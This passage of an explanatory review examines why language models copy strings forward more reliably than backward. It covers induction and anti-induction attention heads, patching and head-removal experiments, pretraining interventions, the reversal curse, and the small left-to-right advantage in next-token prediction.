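The loss, the measure of error that training reduces, covered only the answer, so the models were not trained to predict the random string.

Training inputs had 4 to 100 characters, with one token per character, and test inputs had 101 to 200. In the copying tasks, the training limit of 100 included both the string and its copy, so the longest training strings had about 50 characters. In the retrieval tests, every occurrence of the query token was in the first half of the string, so the model had to use information from far back in the input.

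Veitsman and colleagues added a random number, up to almost 200, to all the position numbers in each training string, so K R Q M might occupy positions 1 to 4 in one step and 131 to 134 in another. Without this offset, fine-tuning would have involved only the first 100 or so of GPT-2's position vectors. A mistake on a longer string might then have come from vectors that the model had never used for the task, even if its copying method was sound.

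These offsets also make it harder to copy backward by position alone. They change the sum of the predicting and source positions, even among strings of the same length, so the model can't simply memorize the sum.

### Accuracy on longer strings

The fine-tuned models did what the theory predicts. On the longer test strings, they stayed perfectly accurate on every task that has a C-RASP program and became less accurate on every task that has none. The prompted Llama and Qwen models had followed a different pattern:

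| Task | C-RASP program | Prompted Llama and Qwen, right or forward | Fine-tuned GPT-2 on longer strings, both directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, unique query token | yes | fairly good | perfect |
| Copying, unique tokens | yes | nearly perfect | perfect |
| Retrieval, first occurrence | yes | poor | perfect |
| Retrieval, last occurrence | no | poor | less accurate |
| Copying, repeated tokens | no | nearly perfect | less accurate |

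The training loss reached zero on all ten tasks, so the models that failed on longer strings had learned the shorter ones. Fine-tuned models retrieved from the first occurrence with perfect accuracy. Prompted models do this task badly, probably because they had too little training on it. Accuracy dropped on copying repeated tokens, but this test used longer inputs than the prompted models' maximum of 50 characters, so the drop doesn't show that fine-tuning made GPT-2 worse at copying them.

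Veitsman and colleagues report accuracy only for runs in which the training loss reached zero. They used four to eight random seeds per task, which affected only the data order and position offsets because every run started from the same pretrained model. The results show that fine-tuning can close the gap but give little idea of how reliably it does so. The prompting tests didn't include GPT-2, so the two sets of accuracies don't compare one model before and after fine-tuning.

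The same fine-tuning might not work as well for rotary models such as Llama or Qwen, because small rotary models had trouble with longer strings. It might remove the gap between forward and backward copying in a rotary model but leave errors in both directions on longer strings.

The claim that the backward ability is latent in pretrained models also depends on how much training GPT-2 received during fine-tuning. It had about 12,000 steps to learn each copying task, compared with at most 30,000 for the small transformers that started from random parameters. These step counts aren't strictly comparable, because fine-tuning used a learning rate of 0.00001, a hundredth of the rate used for the small models on unique-token copying, and so changed the parameters less at each step. Even so, GPT-2 could have built much of its backward circuit during fine-tuning. Veitsman and colleagues don't discuss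 whether backward copying took longer to learn than forward copying, which could help show whether the ability was already latent.

### How the attention heads changed

To find out what fine-tuning had changed inside the model, Veitsman and colleagues scored its attention heads on copying strings of 3 to 10 unique tokens. A head's anti-induction score is its average attention to the matching token in the original string, and its induction score is its average attention to the token after that.

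They then compared the highest-scoring tenth of heads before and after fine-tuning. Training on forward copying raised the induction scores, and training on backward copying raised the anti-induction scores, which removed the imbalance from pretraining.

In the fine-tuned models, the largest induction scores after forward training and the largest anti-induction scores after backward training were in the top third of the layers. In the pretrained models, induction heads were in later layers than anti-induction heads. Veitsman and colleagues connect this with induction being more robust, but they don't explain why a head in a later layer should be more reliable. A head's position seems weaker evidence of its reliability than the size of its score.

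A high anti-induction score also doesn't prove that a head reads the stored predecessor. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Ji-An, Benna and colleagues, 2024) describes a duplicate token head in GPT-2 Small that attends most strongly to the earlier occurrence of the current token. Such a head can supply the first step of Q-composition, so it could get a high anti-induction score while supporting forward copying.

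### Removing one circuit at a time

Patching avoids this problem because it tests whether the model's output depends on a particular activation, a vector the model computes during a run. Veitsman and colleagues used patching to break the link between the previous-token head and the later head.

The researchers first ran the model while blocking it from storing each token's predecessor. When any head at the position of Q in K R Q M attended to the position of R, they replaced the value it received from there with zeros. They did the same for every other pair of neighbours in the original string, and saved the keys and values that all heads computed in this run.

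They then ran the model a second time without the block, but replaced either keys or values with the saved versions:

| | Removing induction | Removing anti-induction |
|---|---|---|
| Latest token in the copy | R | Q |
| Position it reads in the original | Q | Q |
| What the saved version replaces | the key | the value |
| Effect | R no longer matches the position of Q | the head still finds Q but can't read R there |

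The replacement applied only when the token in the first row attended to the position in the second row. Everything else in the run stayed the same.

The block is thorough because of the causal mask. Positions before R can't contain any information about R, so the position of Q can get R's identity only by reading the position of R. Once every head receives zeros from there, no other route remains. (A faint trace could survive in the attention weights, since the more attention R receives, the less is left for other tokens.)

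Changing all heads at once also prevents other heads from taking over. Ji-An and colleagues removed only some heads in their experiments, and they warn that the remaining heads may compensate and make the removed ones look unimportant.

The test set was 100 random strings of lowercase letters. No letter repeated within a string, so each string had at most 26 letters. Base models, which had not been fine-tuned, also received ten worked examples of the task before each string.

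In pretrained models, removing the induction path severely impaired forward copying but barely affected backward copying. Removing the anti-induction path severely impaired backward copying and left forward copying intact. In the fine-tuned models, removing either path reduced accuracy to zero in the corresponding direction and didn't change it in the other. Veitsman and colleagues report the same pattern across models and string lengths, although they don't name the pretrained models they patched in their description.

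### Does a weak circuit cause the gap?

Psychologists call this pattern a double dissociation, in which one intervention damages only the first of two abilities and another damages only the second. General damage is an unlikely explanation, since a patch that merely disrupted the model should have harmed copying in both directions.

The survival of copying in the other direction is less impressive than the damage, because the method partly guarantees it. Removing induction changes only what the R in the copy reads at the original Q. In a backward copy, the anti-induction circuit needs to read the original R at this point, and the patch doesn't change that. Likewise, removing anti-induction doesn't change what the induction circuit needs to read in a forward copy.

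The damage is more informative because it is evidence against other methods of copying. A model that located its source by distance or position number would not need information about which token came before Q. The patch leaves position vectors in place, so copying by these methods should largely have survived. The fine-tuned models kept no useful copying ability, which suggests that they relied entirely on stored predecessors, at least for short strings. In the pretrained models the damage was severe but apparently not always total, so they may have had a weak alternative.

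Removing the induction path also did not improve backward copying, which counts against the idea that induction overpowers the anti-induction circuit. But if the pretrained models already reversed these short strings well, they had little room to improve, and induction could still interfere with reversing longer ones.

The evidence that the anti-induction circuit is weak comes from the head scores and the models' errors, not from the patching experiment. Removing a strong circuit would damage backward copying just as much. To test directly whether the circuit's weakness causes the errors, researchers could amplify the output of the anti-induction heads in a pretrained model, without fine-tuning, and check whether the errors disappear.

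The experiment also doesn't show how many heads are in each circuit, because the patch changes all of them together. Veitsman and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in the strength and prevalence of the two kinds of head, but the patching results are compatible with a backward circuit that runs through many heads or only one. Removing heads one by one, in order of their scores, would give a better estimate of the number.

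The success of fine-tuning also does not explain why the gap exists. Fine-tuning would repair a weak backward circuit whether it was weak because ordinary text has too few examples of backward copying or because the circuit takes longer to learn.

### Retrieval heads

Attention heads that copy from the context also appear in research on long documents. In 2025, Wu, Wang and colleagues used a needle-in-a-haystack test to identify what they called retrieval heads. They hid a short passage (the needle) in a long text and asked the model a question that the passage answers. As the model copied the answer, they recorded where each head attended most strongly. A head scores 0.7 if its strongest attention is on the token being copied for seven of the needle's ten tokens.

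The prompts contain no worked examples, whereas studies of induction heads usually use repeated sequences or several examples. The needle is also distinctive enough that the model can't predict it from the surrounding text. A high score therefore shows that a head follows the copied text in a fairly natural task.

An induction head can score well on this test, but an anti-induction head would score close to zero in both directions because it attends to the match for the latest token rather than the token being copied. Veitsman and colleagues' statement that retrieval heads include both types therefore doesn't fit the scoring rule.

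To count as a retrieval head in backward copying, a head would have to attend directly to R when the latest token is Q. This would require a different method, such as looking up the position before the match.

### The comparison with human recall

Memory researchers have long compared how readily people move forward and backward through a list. In a free-recall experiment, participants study a list of words and then name them in any order. After naming one word, they tend to name another from nearby in the list, more often a later word than an earlier one. The lag is the number of places from the first word named to the next, with a minus sign if the move is backward. If the list is K R Q M and someone has just named Q, then M is at lag +1 and R is at lag −1.

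Ji-An and colleagues applied the same analysis to attention heads. They showed models 100 common words in random order, followed by the same words again, and measured how strongly each word in the second list attended to words at each lag in the first. Induction heads in GPT-2 Small resembled people in that their attention scores were higher for words near the matching word than for distant ones, and higher for words after it than for words before it.

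The researchers also compared the heads with the contextual maintenance and retrieval model (CMR), an influential theory of free recall. According to CMR, people associate each word with a gradually changing mental context that contains traces of recent words. If a list contains K, then R, then Q, the context for Q contains a trace of R, but the context for K does not. Recalling R therefore favors later words. It also brings back the context from just before R, which makes nearby words on both sides easier to recall, so people sometimes move backward.

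The causal mask creates a similar asymmetry in a transformer. Across 12 models, including Qwen-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B, CMR matched the attention of the top induction heads much better than a bell-shaped curve with the same number of adjustable parameters. The heads may still work differently from CMR, and Ji-An and colleagues leave open whether CMR describes the mechanism in larger models.

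These attention scores provide little evidence about anti-induction, because an anti-induction head attends to lag 0 and reads the preceding token there. Low attention at lag −1 therefore doesn't indicate a weak anti-induction circuit. In addition, most of the heads compared were induction heads, which by definition favour lag +1.

Mistry, Bajaj and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers*, trained GPT-2 Small and Medium from scratch on ordinary text and similarly selected the heads whose attention peaked at lag +1. Attention in these heads fell off gradually over the next few tokens after the peak, but showed no such gradual slope before the match.

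They also measured the probability that the whole model assigns to each neighbour of a repeated token, using an input of 500 tokens in random order followed by a repeat of the middle one. This measure is more useful for comparing the directions because it includes the effect of every head, regardless of where an anti-induction head attends. After about 1,000 training steps, the probability of the token at lag +1 had risen roughly tenfold. Removing the 5 percent or so of heads with the highest induction scores eliminated the preference for this token. Removing the same number of other heads from the same layers had a much smaller effect.

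Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, repeated the test with larger models, averaging over 5,000 random orders of the 500 tokens. They used base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Qwen and Gemma preferred the following token in both versions. Mistral did so only after instruction tuning, and its base version preferred to repeat the current token. Llama had only a slight preference for the following token.

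No model showed a peak at lag −1, the preceding token, which was about as probable as any other token in the list. People, by contrast, choose the preceding word more often than any word except the following one. This is the clearest independent sign that pretrained models favour the following token over the preceding one, although it measures their behaviour without instructions.

A model's default behavior can differ greatly from its ability. Llama gave the following token only about a 0.1 percent probability in this test, yet the same model copies strings forward almost perfectly when a prompt shows it the task. One repeated word at the end of a random list may be weak evidence that the list will start again. With several earlier repetitions, as in *Beyond Semantics*, an instruction-tuned Llama did prefer the following token. Likewise, a model could have some ability to copy backward even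 if it shows no peak at lag −1.

Bajaj and colleagues then removed whole attention heads. For the base models, the probability of the following token changed as follows:

| Base model | No heads removed | 100 induction heads removed | 100 random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.10% | 0.09% | 0.93% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.06% | 0.01% | 0.09% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.17% | 0.03% | 0.27% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.13% | 0.21% | 0.48% |

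The random heads all came from outside the 300 with the highest induction scores. In three of the four models, removing them made the following token more probable, so some of these heads may normally work against forward copying. Copy-suppression heads would have this effect, but the experiment didn't identify them. In Gemma, removing random heads did nearly as much damage as removing induction heads, so the result for that model is less specific to induction heads.

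A second experiment tested copying. The prompts alternated lists of 14 different letters with copies of them, and the model had to copy the last list. With all heads intact, the instruction-tuned Llama moved correctly from one letter to the next with a probability of 0.98, and Qwen with 0.97. After Bajaj and colleagues removed 50 induction heads, Llama's probability fell to 0.28, compared with 0.90 after they removed 50 random heads. Qwen's fell to zero, compared with 1.00 after the removal of 50 random heads. Removing 100 random heads also reduced Qwen's probability to zero, so the difference between removing induction heads and random heads holds only while the rest of the model remains largely intact.

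This agrees with the patching result for forward copying in two models from the families with a measured direction gap. It also adds a control that Veitsman and colleagues don't report, which is removing random heads. But all the lists had to be copied in their original order, so evidence that backward copying depends on anti-induction heads still comes only from the patching experiment. Researchers could test this independently by using the same prompts with reversed copies, ranking the heads by anti-induction score and removing them in the same way.

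## Pretraining experiments that try to change the copying circuits

Fine-tuning on backward copying strengthened GPT-2's anti-induction heads, so more training can improve this weaker circuit. It may start out weaker because pretraining includes too little backward copying. Ordinary text often repeats a sequence in its original order but seldom in reverse, so induction often helps a model predict the next token and anti-induction rarely does. Veitsman and colleagues favour this explanation but didn't analyse any pretraining data to test it.

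Other groups have changed the training data or the model and measured the effect on the copying heads. Their results explain fairly well how text produces induction heads, but there is much less evidence on anti-induction. One experiment added reversed sequences to pretraining and found almost no sign of anti-induction heads, but its test could have missed them.

### What ordinary text rewards

Language models have many chances to copy during pretraining. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) reports that about 60 percent of the tokens in FineWeb-Edu, a popular pretraining dataset of web pages, appear earlier in the same context of about 4,000 tokens. This figure counts single tokens, so it doesn't show whether their neighbours also recur, or in which order.

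How strongly training rewards a copying head depends on how often the head's suggestion is right. Suppose a token occurs for the second time. Its old right neighbour follows again with frequency q, and the model currently gives that neighbour a probability of p. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. On average, its slope with respect to the neighbour's logit is

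p − q.

Training therefore raises the logit when q is larger than p and lowers it when q is smaller. The same formula applies to the left neighbour, with its own p and q. As an invented example, suppose the old right neighbour comes next 30 percent of the time, but the model gives it a probability of 2 percent. An induction head can then improve the model's predictions a lot. If the old left neighbour comes next 1 percent of the time and the model already gives it that probability, an anti-induction head would not improve its predictions.

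Grammar can make the left neighbour an especially bad guess for the next word. If "of the" appears in a text, a later "the" will almost never be followed by "of", even though "of" is one of the most common words in English.

An anti-induction head that is always active also makes predictions worse in forward repeats, because it promotes the left neighbour when the right one comes next. A useful anti-induction circuit must therefore switch off in forward repeats and act only when something in the context indicates a reversal.

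Some texts do contain reversed sequences. An algebra book may state that a + b = b + a, and a web page that opens a section, then a paragraph and then a link has to close them in the opposite order. But punctuation usually separates the names, so the token to the left of "link" is a bracket, not "paragraph". Anti-induction alone would return the wrong token, as it does for the lines of a commit log.

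Training a model on text from last token to first would not give it practice at reversing a pair either. The sequence K R … K R becomes R K … R K, which still repeats a pair in the same order.

The most direct test of the data explanation would be to count, for each recurring token in a training corpus, how often the next token is the one that followed it earlier and how often it is the one that preceded it earlier. The second count matters for anti-induction, but research on induction heads has concentrated on the first.

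### Which texts produce induction heads

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on 1 billion tokens of web text. In one experiment, they kept everything else fixed and varied the share of passages in which a pair of neighbouring tokens occurred more than once. Induction heads became stronger as this share rose, and none formed when it was only 30 percent. None formed with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer either, probably because such short contexts contain few repeats.

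Aoyama and colleagues also used artificial data, and found that whether induction heads form depends largely on how often pairs of tokens repeat and how reliably they do so. Reliability here means roughly how consistently the first token, when it recurs, is followed by the same second token. This agrees with the formula above, since the total reward depends both on how often a token recurs and on how far q exceeds p.

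*Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) makes a similar point with an artificial language. When each token is drawn from fixed probabilities that depend only on the token before it, sequences often lack consistent repeats, and induction heads don't form. Two-layer transformers do learn them when certain trigger tokens are always followed by the same output token.

Induction heads also form early. Aoyama and colleagues found that the number of training tokens before they appear is approximately

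574,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38,

where B is the number of sequences in each training step and C is the length of a sequence in tokens. The size of the model made no significant difference. For 64 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 110 million tokens, which is a small part of any normal pretraining run.

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, used influence functions to find which texts contribute most to induction heads. Influence functions estimate how much a measurement on the trained model would change if one training sample had counted slightly more. The measurement is usually the model's loss on some test, but here it was the strength of a particular attention head. The samples with the most influence on induction heads were highly repetitive: XML files, LaTeX documents, program code, database rows and a repeated string of meaningless characters.

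Chen and colleagues then checked these estimates by retraining Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. Removing the most influential samples, at most 10 percent of the total, delayed or weakened the induction heads, while duplicating those samples made the heads form sooner. Removing or duplicating the same number of random samples had no such effect.

The scores eventually reached similar levels in all these models, so the repetitive samples mainly affected how soon the heads formed. Induction scores still rose when the researchers ignored a random 95 percent of the samples during training. Forward repetition is apparently common enough that a model will learn induction from almost any large sample of text.

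The method also worked for previous-token heads. Both copying circuits use these heads, so training on text that rewards induction should also produce the first half of the anti-induction circuit, with only the later head missing. Applying the same method to anti-induction heads could show which texts, if any, help them form.

### Adding reversed sequences to pretraining

Mohammed Sabry and Anya Belz tried to supply the missing practice directly in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*. They trained rotary models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters on the Pile, a public collection of text, using about 20 training tokens per parameter. Their method, Bi-Induct, mixes short artificial snippets into this text. Each snippet consists of 20 random tokens, a space and the same 20 tokens in either the original or the reverse order. At each size, some models received only forward snippets, some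 only reversed ones, some a random mixture of both and some none.

The software inserted a snippet before each natural passage with a probability that started at 50 percent and fell steadily to zero by the end of training. A snippet has 41 tokens, and a natural passage could have up to 1,024. If every passage had been full length, snippets would have made up about 2 percent of the tokens at the start and 1 percent over the whole run.

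The smallest model still saw roughly half a million snippets or more in its 2.6 billion training tokens. The fine-tuning that largely closed GPT-2's gap used 750,000 examples of backward copying, counting repeats, so a lack of examples is not an obvious reason for Bi-Induct to fail. But that GPT-2 model was larger, had already finished pretraining and practised nothing else during fine-tuning.

Sabry and Belz trained all models of the same size with the same amount of computation, so the snippets replaced some natural text. This made the models worse at predicting ordinary text. The table gives their perplexity on passages from the Pile that they had not trained on. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

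| Snippets in training | 0.13 billion parameters | 0.5 billion | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.8 | 16.0 | 14.1 |
| Forward | 25.8 | 17.9 | 14.9 |
| Reversed | 26.2 | 18.2 | 14.9 |
| Mixed | 26.2 | 18.2 | 14.9 |

The drop in performance was smaller in larger models and almost the same in both directions, so it probably comes from having less natural text or from training on random tokens, not from reversal itself.

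The snippets had no visible effect on anti-induction. The highest score of any head was about 0.01 in the smallest models, 0.04 in the middle size and 0.02 in the largest. A head that spread its attention evenly would score about 0.001, so these heads attended slightly more to the matching token, but far too weakly to copy from it reliably. The 0.04 came from training with forward snippets, and the 0.02 from training with no snippets.

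Sabry and Belz also tested whether the models relied on their induction heads. They removed the head with the highest induction score from each layer and measured accuracy on 19 simple tasks with worked examples, such as capitalizing a word. Accuracy fell by 15 to 23 percent of its original value in models trained only on natural text, and by 5 to 19 percent in those trained with snippets. At every model size, accuracy fell the most in the models trained without snippets.

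They conclude that snippets can make induction heads more visible without making the model depend on them more. The result is unreliable for the smallest models. The one trained on natural text alone got only about 5 percent of answers right to begin with, and removing random heads improved its score by 17 percent.

### Did an anti-induction circuit form?

Sabry and Belz interpret the low scores as evidence that no meaningful anti-induction heads formed. If they are right, this is evidence against the simplest version of the data explanation, under which practice in reversing sequences should have produced the circuit. However, ordinary text may have diluted the practice too much. Alternatively, V-composition may be harder to learn than K-composition, in which case scarce data would be only part of the reason for the gap.

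The models may also have learned to reverse snippets without this showing up in the scores, because the test sequences differed from the snippets in several ways:

| | Reversed snippets | Test sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the second half | reversed | original |
| Tokens in each half | 20 | 500 |
| Distance between a token and its match | 2 to 40 | 501 |
| When the model received them | mostly in the first half of training | after training |

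The order of the test sequences matters most. The anti-induction score measures attention to the matching token, but the second half of each sequence always repeated the first in its original order, so the correct next token was always the one to the right of the match. A model that had learned when to reverse might well have switched off its anti-induction circuit on these sequences, so it could score close to zero and still reverse every snippet correctly.

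The distance to the match could matter too. Sabry and Belz chose long test sequences so that the test would not simply repeat the training snippets. This is reasonable for induction, because natural text repeats sequences at many distances, and the induction heads in the smaller models did score well. Training examples of reversal, however, came almost entirely from snippets in which the match was at most 40 tokens away. Since rotary encoding lets attention depend on distance, a head could have learned to attend only that far back.

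The timing of the snippets is a weaker objection. By the formula from Aoyama and colleagues, induction heads should have formed about 4 percent of the way through the smallest model's training, when snippets were still frequent. Three quarters of the snippets came in the first half of training, and the researchers measured heads only at the end, so they could have missed an anti-induction circuit that formed around the same time as the induction heads and later weakened. But they also reduced the learning rate over the run, so the parameters changed least when reversed snippets were rarest.

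The low scores still partly support the original interpretation. A head that always attended to the earlier occurrence of the current token, like the duplicate token head in GPT-2 Small, would have scored highly even on forward repeats, so no strong head of this simple type was active at a distance of 501 tokens.

Accuracy on backward copying would help settle the question, but none of the 33 evaluation tasks requires the model to reverse a sequence or find a left neighbour in the prompt. One task requires the previous item in a familiar series, such as the day before Tuesday, but the model has to recall that from training rather than find it in the prompt.

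The task closest to reversing a list is choosing its last item, which is also the first step in reversing it. With lists of five, the largest models trained on reversed snippets were right 5.6 percent of the time, compared with 3.9 percent for those trained only on natural text. Both did much better at choosing the first item, at 33 and 56 percent respectively. But they were about as bad at choosing the middle item as the last, so direction alone doesn't explain the difference.

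A better test would be to give the trained models new reversed snippets and measure the loss on the second half. A model that assigned equal probability to each of the 20 tokens in the first half would have a loss of about 3.0, the natural logarithm of 20. If it also excluded the tokens that had already appeared in the second half, its average loss would be about 2.1. To get a loss near zero, it would have to predict the tokens in reverse order.

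A low loss on reversed snippets would support the data explanation, because it would show that practice during pretraining is enough to teach backward copying. In that case, the model would have a backward copying circuit that the attention scores did not detect. A high loss throughout training would suggest that the circuit never formed and that this amount of practice was not enough. If the loss fell early and rose later, the model would have learned to reverse and then lost the ability as the snippets became rarer.

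### Adding a separate copying head

Godey and Artzi changed the model instead of the training data. They added a copy-paste head, which points to earlier positions in the context and copies the tokens there straight into the prediction. The probability of a token v becomes

(1 − λ) × p_LM(v) + λ × p_copy(v),

where p_LM is the model's ordinary prediction and p_copy(v) is the total weight that the new head gives to positions containing v. The model computes λ at each step, so it can copy when this helps and otherwise rely on its ordinary prediction. Training uses only the usual next-token loss and never specifies when to copy.

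They trained models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, with and without the new head, and tested the largest ones on sequences of 64 random tokens followed by the same 64 tokens. The standard models had 13 to 15 induction heads (those with an induction score above 0.3), while the copy-paste models had four.

They also copied better. When each half had 1,024 tokens, the copy-paste model with full attention predicted the repeat almost perfectly. The corresponding standard model did worse than if it had given every token in its vocabulary equal probability, because it often assigned high probability to wrong tokens.

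Godey and Artzi conclude that the new head takes over copying that standard models spread across many induction heads. This fits the idea that training develops a circuit only as far as it reduces the loss. By the same reasoning, anti-induction heads should remain weak if reversing a sequence rarely helps predict ordinary text.

Another possibility is that the model needs fewer induction heads because each one works better. In a standard model, the output layer removes more than 99 percent of the training signal's magnitude before the signal reaches the rest of the model. The copy-paste head provides a second route that loses much less of it. When Godey and Artzi blocked this route in a small model but kept the head, only about a quarter of the improvement in training loss remained. Their copy-paste models also usually concentrated induction in a single strong head. A better training signal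 might produce one such head where a standard model develops several weaker ones.

The loss of signal in the output layer can't explain the copying gap by itself, because every token passes through this layer whether the model is copying forward or backward.

Godey and Artzi tested copying only in the original order, and their design seems to help that direction more. Suppose the context contains K R Q M and the model has just written Q. The new head can copy M by looking for a stored Q, as an induction head does. To copy R, it would have to point to R's position, which can't contain information about the later Q.

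The new head also can't read the stored R from the position of Q, as an anti-induction head does, because it always copies the token at the position it points to. The rest of the model would first have to determine that the answer is R, or find R's position. The new head could therefore widen the gap between forward and backward copying, unless the better training signal also strengthens the anti-induction circuit. Godey and Artzi have released their models, so other researchers could test this by adding a few examples of reversal to the prompt and reversing the second half of the test sequence.

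## Direction effects in stored facts and in text prediction

The gap between forward and backward copying resembles several other direction effects in language models but is distinct from them. Models that learn a fact in one order often can't recall it in the other. Models also predict text slightly better from left to right than from right to left, and in one experiment a small transformer had more trouble learning pairs of random strings in one direction. The difficulty recalling facts is the most similar to the copying gap because it also seems to arise when training rewards only one direction, but it involves information in the model's parameters rather than in the prompt.

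### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on short statements about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Some statements always put the name first and others always put the description first. The researchers then asked about each fact in both orders, using new wording:

| Order in training | Accuracy in the same order | Accuracy in the reverse order |
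|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

A model trained on "A is B" fails to produce A from B, a failure known as the reversal curse. In the paper that named it, models given a description that had always followed the name in training assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one. The gap between forward and backward copying is much milder, since pretrained models reverse many strings correctly.

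The reversal curse follows from the next-token training objective. A training step on "A is B" makes B more probable after A, but it never requires the model to predict A from B. In a very simple model, W(A, B) could be the logit of B when the input is A. Training on "A is B" raises W(A, B) but doesn't change W(B, A), which is a separate number. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (2024) proves, under simplifying assumptions, that this kind of asymmetry causes the curse in a one-layer transformer, and finds the same asymmetry in trained multi-layer transformers.

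*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) tested which predictions a model must be trained on. The researchers fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on sentences, each preceded by a copy of itself with some words masked, so the model had to fill in the missing words. On the invented celebrities, this raised accuracy in the reverse order from near zero to 45 percent. When they never masked A, accuracy fell back to zero.

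Even the models that succeeded seemed to store the two directions separately. Their internal representations of a fact and its reverse were far apart, and a linear classifier detected no consistent step from one to the other, although this doesn't rule out a more complicated link. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) reports a different remedy that keeps next-token training and only adds regularizing examples to the data.

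In copying, too, practice in one direction mainly strengthens that direction. But a model that practises backward copying learns a procedure it can apply to strings it has never seen. Practice with reversed facts doesn't carry over to other facts. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on extra facts in both orders, and it still couldn't reverse the others. Coda-Forno and colleagues got the same result from ordinary next-token training, even when most facts appeared in both orders.

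A stronger anti-induction circuit wouldn't fix the reversal curse either. If the prompt contains only the question "Who is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'?", the circuit has no earlier occurrence of the title to match and no name next to it to copy.

### When the fact is in the prompt

The reversal curse largely disappears when the prompt contains the fact. Berglund and colleagues gave a statement to GPT-3 models of four sizes, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, and then asked about it in the reverse order. The models scored 100 percent, except that the smallest scored 97 percent in one of the two directions.

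This result doesn't conflict with the weaker performance of Llama and Qwen on left retrieval. The statement before the question contained only one name, and three worked examples showed the model what kind of answer to give. In left retrieval, the model had to pick one character from a string of at least ten, and nothing about the character itself marked it as the answer.

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test by putting the whole set of celebrity statements into the prompt. The model preferred the correct name to three others close to 100 percent of the time. When the model was instead fine-tuned on the same statements, its accuracy was near zero, which is worse than guessing. The fine-tuned model always preferred names that had come after a description in training, so it had learned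 which names to produce but not which description they belonged to. The advantage of prompting over fine-tuning was smaller for comparisons between nonsense words, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon".

The causal mask helps explain why reversal is possible in the prompt. The description comes after the name, so its positions can hold information about the name, just as Q's position can store R. These experiments didn't examine which heads the models used. An anti-induction head that reads only the preceding token wouldn't be enough, because several words separate a name from a film title.

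Listing only the possible answers in the prompt can also help. In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned chat models on the same kind of invented facts, with the name always first. Asked for the name that matched a description, Llama 2 7B scored 0.3 percent on open questions but 65 percent with four names to choose from. The choices let the model start from each name and recall its description in the trained direction. Lin and colleagues therefore attribute the curse to poor backward recall, not to a failure to understand that "A is B" implies "B is A".

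The answer choices didn't help with facts whose training text gave the description before the name. The same model scored 27 percent when choosing a name for a description, close to guessing, although it could produce the name almost perfectly without choices. Lin and colleagues found that models tend to begin their recall from the names in a question, but these facts were trained only from description to name.

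### Recalling the previous line

People who know a song by heart often find it easier to recall the next line than the previous one. *RECALL* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem in language models. GPT-4 correctly continued a line of the US national anthem but gave the wrong answer when asked for the line before it. Llama 3 405B, Gemini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also failed.

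In principle, a model could use Bayes' rule to find the line before a quoted one, using only forward prediction. It would multiply the probability of each candidate line by the probability that the quoted line follows it, then choose the candidate with the highest product. However, there are far too many possible lines to try them all, so the model needs some way to narrow the search.

Nwadike and colleagues propose that repeated phrases let a model recall earlier text using only forward steps. If a model has memorized the sequence K R Q K, it can get from Q back to R because K follows Q and R follows K. A small two-layer transformer learned to do this perfectly. Nwadike and colleagues call the repeated K a cycle token and suggest that titles play this role in real texts. For instance, the phrase "Star-Spangled Banner" appears 73 times in the Wikipedia article on the anthem.

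They also found a practical solution, which was to ask the model for the lines surrounding the quoted one and then ask it to pick out the line before. This worked for all 50 of the well-known texts they tried, with both GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. The result doesn't show that repeated titles made the recall possible, since a model could recite the text from the beginning.

Once the surrounding lines are in the context, the problem becomes left retrieval of a whole line. This was apparently easy for the models, probably because the passages were short and their lines easy to tell apart. This remedy can't close the copying gap, because the pretrained models in the copying experiments already had the text in their prompts.

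### Predicting text from right to left

Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler (2024), in *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models*, compared pairs of identical models. They trained one on ordinary text and the other on the same text with its tokens in reverse order, so that it learned to predict the previous token instead of the next. In theory, a perfect model would have the same total loss in both directions, because both give the probability of the same text. For a text of two tokens,

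P(K) × P(R follows K) = P(R) × P(K precedes R).

Language models predicted text slightly better from left to right than from right to left. For models with 405 million parameters, the loss per token on English was 2.880 forward and 2.902 backward, a difference of 0.76 percent. In French, the difference was 2.65 percent. The forward advantage appeared in every language tested and grew with the length of the context, but the smallest English model, with 5 million parameters, did slightly better backward.

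Papadopoulos and colleagues built a new set of tokens from reversed text and the gap stayed the same, so the direction of tokenization did not cause it. The gap also appeared in larger GRUs and LSTMs, two kinds of recurrent network. These networks have no attention heads, so a difference between induction and anti-induction heads can't explain the effect in them.

Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that some patterns are easier to compute in one direction. For example, multiplying two prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from their product is hard. They trained forward and backward models on lines that gave two primes and then their product. A perfect model would have a total loss of 17.6 in either direction, but the trained models reached about 22 forward and 30 backward. Ordinary language may contain milder versions of this asymmetry, though their experiments don't identify which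 features of language produce it.

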